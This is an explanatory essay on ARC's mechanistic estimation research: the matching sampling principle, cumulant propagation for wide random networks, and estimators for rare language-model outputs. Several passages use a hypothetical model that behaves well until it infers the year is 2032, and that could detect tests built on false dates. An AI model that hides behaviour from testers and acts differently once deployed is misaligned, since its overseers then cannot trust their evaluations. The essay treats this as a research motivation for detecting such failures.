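In the opposite case, a valid argument makes an estimate worse. Christiano and his co-authors consider A + B + C, where each letter is either 1 or −1 and the initial estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. But over the four possible combinations of B and C, the proof lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2.

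A fair test therefore needs many cases. For the AlgZoo networks, ARC proposes averaging the squared error over many networks, produced either by training the same architecture from different random starting points or, with less compute, by adding noise to the weights. The main theorem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is also about the average error over random weights. Averaging reduces the problem of lucky guesses and mistakes that cancel out, but a method can still be accurate without explaining anything.

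*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a contest entry that runs every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the contest's random-sampling reference. It chooses the inputs without using any information about the particular network, so a good score does little to explain why that network's average is what it is.

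The contest rules allow this, because ARC ultimately wants whichever method performs best. But ARC offers a separate prize, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, for the method its staff think most improves understanding. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code. The judges need discretion because they can't identify the best explanation from the score.

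The Alignment Research Center's idea of a mechanistic estimate can require a less accurate answer than sampling would give. Suppose a function always outputs 1, but the only explanation available is a crude argument that its average is 0. An estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, which is correct. According to the center's post, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the untested inputs to behave like the tested ones. It should return 1 only if it can explain why the output is always 1.

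ARC has a second standard, surprise accounting, which comes closer to measuring understanding. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the checks within an explanation are and how surprising the result still is given the explanation. For the network with 10 parameters, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. An explanation is complete if its total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. By this standard, checking a deep network region by region would not count as understanding even if it gave the right accuracy, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC now focuses on squared error for a given amount of computation, which is easier to work with and more relevant to rare failures.

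### When the explanation contains the answer

If the estimator receives an explanation π along with the network, whoever writes π can cheat by including the average itself for the estimator to copy. Requiring π to be short doesn't prevent this, since the average takes up only a few digits.

ARC's repair is to require the same explanation to work for many questions. The computation now takes two inputs, a context c and the usual random input x. The explanation π is fixed before c is drawn at random, and the estimator then estimates the average over x for that c. The score is the estimator's squared error averaged over contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and π can't list all the answers because it can be no longer than roughly the network's own description.

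The repair also helps expose cancelling mistakes. In the earlier example, let c be two bits, one determining whether the sum includes "z AND z" and the other whether it includes "z AND NOT z". Mean propagation is right when the sum includes both terms or neither, but off by 1/4 when it includes only one. With just four contexts, π could still contain all the answers, so real tests need longer contexts.

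ARC requires the estimator to be accurate only on average over c. A context c could encode an arbitrary program for the network to run on x. Since π can't depend on c, an estimator that had to be accurate for every c would need to handle the hardest possible program with no advice about it, and ARC considers this too much to ask.

A fixed numerical target still leaves two gaps. First, if the output barely depends on c, one stored number is enough to answer nearly every question, and only the separate, still informal requirement that the estimate be mechanistic rules this out. Second, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows π to contain information about the answer in some cases. Suppose a training process tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average. No structure in the weights explains that average, so π can only contain the claim that the network is unusual,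 which the estimator has to take as given. ARC accepts this in its post, on the grounds that the selection is a real fact about how the network arose.

The cheat is impossible for networks with random weights, because the weights are the context and π is empty. This makes the contest's scores easy to interpret, but it also means they test estimators without testing any explanations.

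## Why does random sampling matter as a baseline?

A squared error of 10⁻⁵ may be good or bad, depending on how much computing time it took and what a simpler method would have achieved in the same time. ARC's baseline is the average output on N random inputs, and a short calculation gives its expected error.

### The error of an average

Let σ² be the variance of the output on a random input, meaning its expected squared distance from the true average. If we choose the N inputs independently, the variances add, so the sum of the outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the expected squared error of sampling is σ²/N. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

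If a computation outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its output has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Estimating p from 10,000 random samples therefore gives a typical error of at most 0.005. This is hard to beat when p is moderate, because the typical error depends only on p and the number of samples. A grid with ten values for each of 100 inputs would have 10¹⁰⁰ points, but sampling needs no more runs for 100 inputs than for one to reach the same accuracy.

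Random sampling is a poor way to estimate very small probabilities. If a disaster happens on one input in a trillion, a million samples will almost certainly give an estimate of 0. If we happen to see one disaster, our estimate will be one in a million, which is a million times too high. To get within about 10% of the truth, we would need to see roughly 100 disasters, which would take about 10¹⁴ samples.

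If the true probability is p, someone who always answers 0 without running anything has a squared error of p². Sampling N times gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, which is smaller only if N is more than about 1/p. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction by an outside reader, calls someone who always answers 0 a "lazy estimator", whose absolute error is tiny only because p is tiny.

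Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that ARC cares about events too rare to show up in a billion runs because they may become much more common when circumstances change. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032 and then does something completely different. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies and realise it is being tested.

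### Three conditions at once

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post gives an example of how understanding a computation can reduce the number of samples needed. A detector returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic. Suppose we learn from the detector's structure that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and we know from the structure of the model and the input distribution that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

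We would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect to see one catastrophe. But we can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, or 3 million in total. These estimates would be rough, since we would see each condition only about once. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about 300 million runs in total, while estimating the probability of catastrophe directly to the same accuracy would take about 10²⁰.

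We need only 3 million runs because we assume the three conditions are independent. If they actually held together on one input in 10¹², our estimate would be a million times too low, and the runs would almost certainly not include a case that showed the mistake. We would have to learn how the conditions are related from the structure of the model.

Hilton describes how this might look in the 2032 model. One neuron checks the president's name, two others check other details, and the model misbehaves if all three fire at once. An estimator could identify this arrangement even if nobody had found an input that makes all three fire.

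### The principle, clause by clause

The matching sampling principle generalises from such examples. An architecture M is the layout of a computation whose parameters θ, such as a network's weights, are not yet set. Once they are set, M_θ takes a context c and a random input x, both bit strings, and outputs a number. The Alignment Research Center's main version of the principle is as follows.

For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|) such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

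1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The order of "for every" and "there is" means that one estimator has to work for all networks with the same architecture, so it can't include facts about a particular network. Those facts go into π, which may depend on the weights but not on the context or the tolerance.

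An explanation of length O(|θ|) is at most a constant multiple of the length of the network's parameters. ARC wants explanations this short partly because it hopes to learn them alongside the network. It also argues that an object's structure shouldn't take much more space to describe than the object itself, since that much structure in a small object would be an outrageous coincidence.

The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor. For ε = 0.01, this is about 10,000 runs.

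Sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, and the estimator must do at least as well. For example, if the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 1/4. With ε = 0.01, the estimator's expected squared error can then be at most 0.0001 × 1/4 = 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005.

The limit applies to the squared error averaged over random contexts c, so the estimator can make a few large errors. In the same example, it could be wrong by 0.5 on one context in 10,000 if it were exactly right on all the others.

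The last clause, which requires G to be mechanistic, turns a trivial principle into a very strong claim. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* calls the principle bold and gives the example of two chess-playing networks. Playing ten thousand games would be enough to estimate how often one beats the other to within about half a percentage point. According to the principle, a suitable explanation would let an algorithm reach the same accuracy in similar time by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without playing any games.

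### Why ARC believes it

The earlier 100-bit circuit has an average output of about 0.49 rather than the expected 0.5, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.5. ARC argues that a gap of 0.01 is therefore too large to be chance, so the circuit must have some structure that accounts for it.

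Mean propagation can get a circuit's average output wrong when gates reuse inputs. For (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), it gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true average is 1/8, since the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. If the explanation π includes the fact that x₂ appears twice, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit on any input.

Suppose instead that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The gap from 50% needs no further explanation, because the share of heads in 1,024 coin flips typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. So π includes only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator finds the 49% by checking all 1,024 combinations.

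In both cases, the estimator does at least as well as sampling because it has information about what to calculate or check. ARC expects this to hold generally. If an estimator given π does worse than sampling, π must be missing some of the structure. This appealing intuition makes the principle hard to refute with an example, since a supporter can always attribute a failure to an incomplete explanation. Refuting it would require showing that no sufficiently short explanation would have helped.

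### Matching in general, beating in practice

ARC claims only to match sampling, even though structure is so useful, because explanations don't remove the randomness that is left over. Suppose the estimator has time to check only m of the 1,024 combinations. It can count the unchecked ones as half 1s and half 0s. If their outputs are like coin flips, its expected squared error is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), compared with about 1/(4m) for sampling with m runs.

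With m = 10, the estimator's error is about 100 times smaller than sampling's. With m = 512, the estimator's error is 1/8,192 and sampling's is 1/2,048. That fourfold difference is the smallest at any budget in this example. ARC expects many computations to have a similar range of budgets, where even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling.

However, trained networks have a lot of structure that sampling doesn't use. ARC therefore hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will beat it by a wide margin on trained ones. Matching alone doesn't guarantee this, because sampling itself meets that standard without doing any better on trained networks.

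For rare disasters, an estimator needs to beat sampling, because matching it is too easy. Suppose a disaster has probability 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million runs. The principle then allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is the variance divided by the number of runs. The lazy estimator's answer of 0 has a squared error of only 10⁻²⁴, so it meets the limit. The principle requires accuracy for every ε, but for this disaster it rules out an answer of 0 only at budgets of about a trillion runs or more.

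Importance sampling can also handle rare events better than simple sampling. It chooses inputs that make the event more likely, then gives each result less weight to compensate. Hilton thinks the strongest forms of the conjecture have to cover every such method. One way to cover such a method is to treat a single run of it as the computation M and its random choices as the input x. If the method is right on average, the average output of this new computation is the number we want, and matching simple sampling on the new computation means matching the method on the original one.

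### A sampler with no randomness

The main objection to the principle is that sampling with pseudorandom inputs meets every requirement except being mechanistic. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that expands a short string, called a seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Cryptographers widely assume that such generators exist. An estimator could use one to choose its 1/ε² inputs, run the network on them, and average the outputs.

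If these inputs gave noticeably larger errors than random ones, measuring the errors would be an efficient way to tell the generator's output from random bits, and we assume no efficient way exists. So the average error over all seeds is about the same as for ordinary sampling. At least one seed does no worse than this average, and π can contain that seed. The estimator then uses no randomness, and it meets the time and error clauses as long as the generator is fast compared with the network.

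For any one tolerance, we don't need the cryptographic assumption. The formula σ²/N holds whenever each pair of sampled inputs is independent, even if the whole set is not. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to P − 1, where P is prime. We can choose a and b at random from them and sample the points b + a, b + 2a, b + 3a and so on, taking remainders on division by P. Any two of these points are independent, so the expected squared error is exactly σ²/N. Some choice of a and b must do at least as well as the average, so π can consist of those two numbers.

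Two numbers that specify where to sample don't explain how the network works, so any definition of "mechanistic" has to exclude this estimator. ARC has not defined the word.

### Deduction and induction

ARC informally describes sampling as induction and mechanistic estimation as deduction. In the earlier example of 100 inputs that all return 1, sampling gives an estimate of 1. Hilton says that someone who samples assumes that whatever made the output large on these inputs is also present on others, without identifying what it is. Someone using a mechanistic estimator may generalise from one input to another only if they can give the actual reason.

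This rule can require the estimator to ignore strong evidence. If each output were a fair coin flip, the chance of 100 ones in a row would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so there is almost certainly some reason for the pattern. ARC accepts this drawback because of cases like the 2032 model. That model also behaves well on every input its testers try, but the reason it does so doesn't apply to inputs from 2032.

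In a 2025 post, the Alignment Research Center suggests the rule of thumb that an estimator is deductive if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but says this is not entirely correct. In a later overview, the center explains why banning randomness would exclude too much. Its example is the average of a function over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where the function equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise.

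Suppose we pick 1,000 of these numbers at random and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, for a sum of 40. With sampling, we divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate the average as 0.04. If we instead assume that the values are +1 about half the time and unrelated to one another, we can't infer anything about the unchecked values from the checked ones, so we divide 40 by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004. The Alignment Research Center's overview classifies this second calculation as mechanistic, even though it uses the same random numbers, because it doesn't rely on the unchecked values resembling the checked ones.

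The overview applies the same restriction to a computation's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. By this standard, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the three conditions is only partly mechanistic, since each condition's probability comes from sampling. A fully mechanistic estimate would also need to deduce those three probabilities.

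The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes deduction–projection estimators, which alternate between working out one step of a computation exactly and simplifying the result to keep its size manageable. These clearly count as mechanistic, but a simplified description that just lists a function's values at random points does not. A mechanistic estimate can also be crude. For a network that has to choose among 10 numbers, ARC counts a guess of 10% accuracy, made before any analysis, as mechanistic.

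In other cases, whether an estimate counts as sampling depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose x is standard normal and we estimate the average of f(x) as the average of f(1) and f(−1). This estimate is exact whenever f is a polynomial of degree 3 or less. We could describe it as taking two samples and assuming they are typical, which ARC forbids. We could also describe it as deducing the average from the assumption that f is close to a cubic. The overview lists treating functions as low-degree polynomials among the assumptions that mechanistic estimates may use. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a definition based only on what an algorithm computes can't separate the two.

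ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough to do without a definition. According to the 2025 post, their opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide research. Hilton reported "very few edge cases", but conceded that outsiders can't yet check the judgements. This is reasonable for designing algorithms, since researchers only need to agree about the algorithm they are working on. Cumulant propagation is an easy case because it never runs the network on an input. And an estimator that beats sampling by a factor that grows with the size of the network, as ARC's does for wide random networks, is valuable whatever people call it.

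Refuting the principle would be harder, because someone would have to prove that no mechanistic estimator works for some architecture, which nobody can do without a definition of "mechanistic". The agreement within ARC is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the judgements about what is mechanistic come mostly from one small group working on a shared programme. Touretzky and his colleagues, by contrast, found their clashes of intuition by comparing systems that different researchers had built.

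## How well do deduced estimates do against sampling so far?

ARC has matched or beaten sampling on several randomly generated problems, but not yet on a large trained network. Some of its results are proofs, others are experiments, and others are only outlines. The simplest problem is geometric.

### Random half-spaces

A unit vector v in n dimensions defines a half-space, the set of points x whose dot product v·x is at least 0. Given k random unit vectors, we want the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. A random point lies in each one half the time, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ. But two half-spaces overlap more if their vectors point in similar directions. If the vectors have dot product r, the exact probability that a point lies in both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), so r = 0.1 gives 0.26594 rather than 0.25. There is no comparable formula for many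 half-spaces.

The method that the Alignment Research Center outlined in 2025 uses polynomials. Let hₜ(x) equal 1 if x is in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The product of all k functions is 1 exactly when x is in every half-space, so its average is the probability we want. The estimator builds up the product one factor at a time:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next hₜ. The result is no longer a polynomial, because hₜ jumps from 0 to 1.
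3. Replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest mean squared difference from it.
4. After the last half-space, calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

With d = 1, x can be treated as standard normal, which gives the same probability because only the direction of x matters. The best linear approximation to h₁ is 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging over x gives an estimate of 1/4 + r/(2π), or 0.26592 when r = 0.1. The error is about 0.00003, and sampling would need more than 250 million points to make its typical error that small.

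ARC chooses the largest d for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples the estimator is compared against. With n = 100 and 10,000 samples, d is 2. Fitting the polynomials quickly enough was difficult, and ARC did it by writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials. These are uncorrelated when the input is normally distributed, so we can find each one's best coefficient separately.

The approach also works for some other products of random functions. One example is a random CNF formula, which is an AND of many clauses, each an OR of a few randomly chosen variables or their negations. The aim is to estimate how often a random assignment satisfies the formula. A clause with three different variables fails 1/8 of the time, so presuming the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)ᵐ for m such clauses. The corrections to this estimate come from variables that appear in several clauses.

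Another example is the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. To compute a permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. This doesn't look like an average, but it can be written as one:

perm(A) = E[x₁x₂⋯xₙ · ∏ᵢ(aᵢ₁x₁ + ⋯ + aᵢₙxₙ)],

where each xⱼ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When we multiply out the brackets, every term that uses some column twice averages to 0, which leaves exactly the products in the permanent.

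The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in a 2025 post that the half-space method competes with sampling in theory and in practice, but the post contains neither a full proof nor any error figures. ARC later wrote a paper on expectations of random products. The method also depends on how the vectors arise, and ARC had no general solution for vectors drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

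Wu (2025) named this kind of algorithm in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. Here, multiplying by hₜ is the deduction, and fitting a polynomial to the result is the projection. One can also alternate deduction and projection on a neural network, one layer at a time.

### What cumulants measure

For neural networks, ARC describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are summary statistics of a probability distribution. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. Higher cumulants are defined by splitting the average of a product into groups in every possible way:

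E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

Setting κ(X, Y) to 0 in the first line gives the presumption of independence. The last term of the second line is the part that the means and covariances don't account for. For example, let X and Y be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is 0. But XYZ is always 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. When variables are jointly normal, all their cumulants of order three and above are 0.

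Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the input and uses each layer's cumulants to estimate the next layer's. It tracks cumulants up to some order K and mostly leaves out the higher-order ones.

### One layer at a time

With K = 2, the method is covariance propagation, and each layer takes two steps:

1. **Weighted sums.** If the incoming values have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by the weight matrix W gives sums with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
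2. **Activation function.** The estimator treats the sums as jointly normal and calculates the mean and variance of each output. For two different neurons, it multiplies the covariance of their sums by the average slope of the activation function at each one. For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the sum is positive.

Suppose x and y are independent standard normal inputs, and the first layer's sums are x and 0.6x + 0.8y. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The estimate of the new covariance multiplies the original covariance by each sum's probability of being positive, which gives 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15. The true covariance is about 0.18.

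The next layer subtracts the second value from the first and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. Treating the difference as normal gives an average output of √0.382/√(2π), or about 0.247. The exact answer is 0.178, and ignoring the covariance would have given 0.329. Tracking the covariance removes more than half the error, but sampling would typically match that accuracy with only 28 runs.

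Most of the remaining error comes from treating the difference as normally distributed, when it is exactly 0 about 35% of the time. ARC studies wide networks because each sum in them combines hundreds of values, so by the central limit theorem it is usually much closer to normal.

For larger K, the estimator also tracks relations among three or more neurons. The first step stays exact for the cumulants it is given. The formula for the second step adds up many combinations of the sums' cumulants, weighted by coefficients from a Hermite expansion of the activation function. The estimator keeps only the combinations that matter most in a wide network.

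A straightforward version of this doesn't work well. The covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. Cutting the formula short is therefore fairly harmless for terms with different neurons, but not for terms where the same neuron appears twice. ARC fixes this by handling powers of a single neuron separately. When K is odd, the estimator also tracks one number that summarises part of the next order, which for K = 1 is the total variance.

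When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) removed both repairs, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. Cumulant propagation itself dates from 2022, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the discovery of the repairs to the decision to aim at beating sampling. This is good evidence that sampling was a useful baseline for research, since it gave ARC a reason to analyse exactly how large the error was and where it came from.

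### Proofs for wide networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers networks in which every layer has n neurons and the weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output on standard normal inputs. The researchers then average the squared error over many networks.

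The squared error of cumulant propagation is roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ, and the basic version takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs for the same error, and each run takes time proportional to n², for a total of nᴷ⁺². The basic version is therefore faster by about a factor of n when the target squared error is about 1/nᴷ. But K has to be a whole number, so a squared error slightly below 1/nᴷ requires K + 1, which takes about as long as sampling. Across all error targets, the basic version is only guaranteed to match sampling, up to a constant factor.

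When K is at least 3, a factorized version stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, which saves another factor of n. This version is guaranteed to beat sampling by a factor proportional to n when the target squared error is at most about 1/n².

Both guarantees assume a fixed number of layers, a width that grows without limit, and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. The full proof uses a simplified algorithm that works only for polynomials. The paper gives a detailed proof sketch for the Hermite-based algorithm that ARC tested, again with polynomial activation functions, and discusses what a proof for other functions would need.

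### Measured errors

ARC tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4 and five random seeds for each setting. It computed the reference averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs.

For the same number of arithmetic operations at width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

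The method did badly on narrow networks, where increasing K could make the estimate worse. It also got worse with depth, a problem sampling doesn't have. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and its measurements roughly fit this.

The comparison also depends on counting operations instead of seconds. ARC's code does a lot of redundant work that the counts leave out, and it spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. When timed on a GPU, it beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers but lost in many other settings. Better code could probably close much of this gap. The operation counts are therefore a fair measure of the mathematical idea, but they don't yet show that using it saves time.

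### Rare events and training

To test rare events, ARC replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, counting the threshold layer. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as many operations as 5,695 random runs. That many runs are almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,695.

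The method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. It was more accurate than every other method until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than always answering 0.

ARC also used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each threshold's input, then extrapolated from these to the rare event. This worked better than counting rare events directly, but not as well as deducing the cumulants from the weights. So the gain came partly from the deduction and not only from extrapolating.

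These results are encouraging, but the rare events were values far out in the tail of a nearly normal distribution. A trained model that misbehaves only when it infers that the year is 2032 could fail in a very different way that depends on a specific combination of neurons and barely affects low-order cumulants.

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, it can also serve as a training target. ARC trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. One version used covariance propagation to estimate the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The other used ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same compute per step. After 256 steps both had worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

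ARC suggests two reasons. The estimate's guarantees hold for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. The estimate also makes the same kind of error at every step, whereas errors from random batches tend to cancel over many steps.

Wu had a better result with a small recurrent network trained on a toy task. A tiny change in a network's weights usually doesn't flip any of its answers, so the accuracy measured on a batch stays the same and ordinary training can't use it to improve the weights. Researchers normally train on a substitute, cross-entropy loss. Wu instead trained on a smooth, deduced estimate of the accuracy, which often gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy did. This is evidence that deduced estimates can be useful on a trained network, though this one was very small and its task was simple.

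### Beyond random weights

Even for random MLPs, ARC doesn't know how to match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking. The theory also doesn't cover random convolutional networks or transformers. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so interesting structure can arise even when the weights are random.

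Training is an even harder obstacle. Every network starts out random, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. It says the inductive step, which has to account for training, will be much more difficult. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that tracks only low orders would miss them. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one trained layer, but it has no general method for finding which cumulants to track.

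Cumulant propagation also needs an input distribution with a known formula, such as the standard normal. It doesn't work directly if all we have is a collection of real photographs or documents.

### Rare outputs in language models

ARC had tested some less fully deduced estimates on trained transformers before the work on random MLPs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often three small language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next.

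The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Wu and Hilton chose each token independently, apart from a few fixed ones. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

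They compared importance sampling with an approach they called activation extrapolation. One version of importance sampling adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. Activation extrapolation fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target.

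The better extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), relies on the presumption of independence. It splits the vector of values just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A fast sorting procedure counts how many would produce the target, without having to check each one. The other method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

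Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the simple normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than the baseline Wu and Hilton used to represent ordinary sampling, which gives the best constant answer for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that adjusts tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked better on the larger ones.

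Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. If a model computed the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random would still give a good estimate of that hash's probability. This is a sound reason to keep working on extrapolation, although the language models in the experiment didn't have this problem. QLD is also only partly mechanistic, because it takes its two sets of parts from sampled inputs.

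Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, which penalizes those two errors equally, gave much the same results. Neither score works for an estimate of 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

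In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and distributions, but with a score that stays finite when an estimate is 0 and doesn't need the fitted formula. Without that formula, the importance sampling methods often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, so their lead in 2024 may have partly come from it. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to its assumption of independence, since two parts can be uncorrelated but still dependent.

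They also introduced a new method that starts with many internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimate, so six rounds that each keep a tenth would give one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because its estimates tended to be high.

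The new method is a sampler, so its success doesn't show that deduction works on transformers. It also makes its own independence assumption, because it draws vectors from a fitted distribution that treats their coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates, mainly on the hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails of that distribution.

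## Must an explanation make sense to people?

For a trained network, an estimator needs an explanation π as well as the weights. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), π could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to read it. ARC wants a complete explanation, whereas most interpretability researchers want a partial one that people can follow, such as "this neuron holds the largest number so far".

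The logicians could not give up readability, because their only standard was what seemed reasonable to people. But giving it up may not make explanations easier to find. In an earlier post, the Alignment Research Center guessed that the computational obstacles to finding its kind of explanation would cause similar trouble for human-readable ones. And if people can't read the explanations, we need another way to tell which of two is better.

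Christiano and colleagues begin with the benefits of a short proof. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A short proof of this would show which features of the circuit are responsible, and therefore how an engineer could change the circuit without losing the property. Testing a sample of inputs would not show this. It works equally well on a circuit that someone has scrambled to hide how it operates, whereas finding a short proof would require undoing the scrambling. Length is therefore a natural candidate for a measure of an explanation's quality.

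### Counting bits

Statisticians already use length to choose between hypotheses. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best hypothesis is the one that minimizes the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to describe the data using it. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Listing the results takes 1,000 bits. If we use about 10 bits to state that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, an efficient code needs only about 469 more for the results, for a total of about 479. A hypothesis that lists every flip leaves nothing else to describe, but takes 1,000 bits to state.

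The 2022 paper suggests a similar score for an explanation π of a statement φ:

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the estimator assigns to φ when given π, and |π| is the length of π. With logarithms to base 2, both are in bits. A perfect score would be 0.

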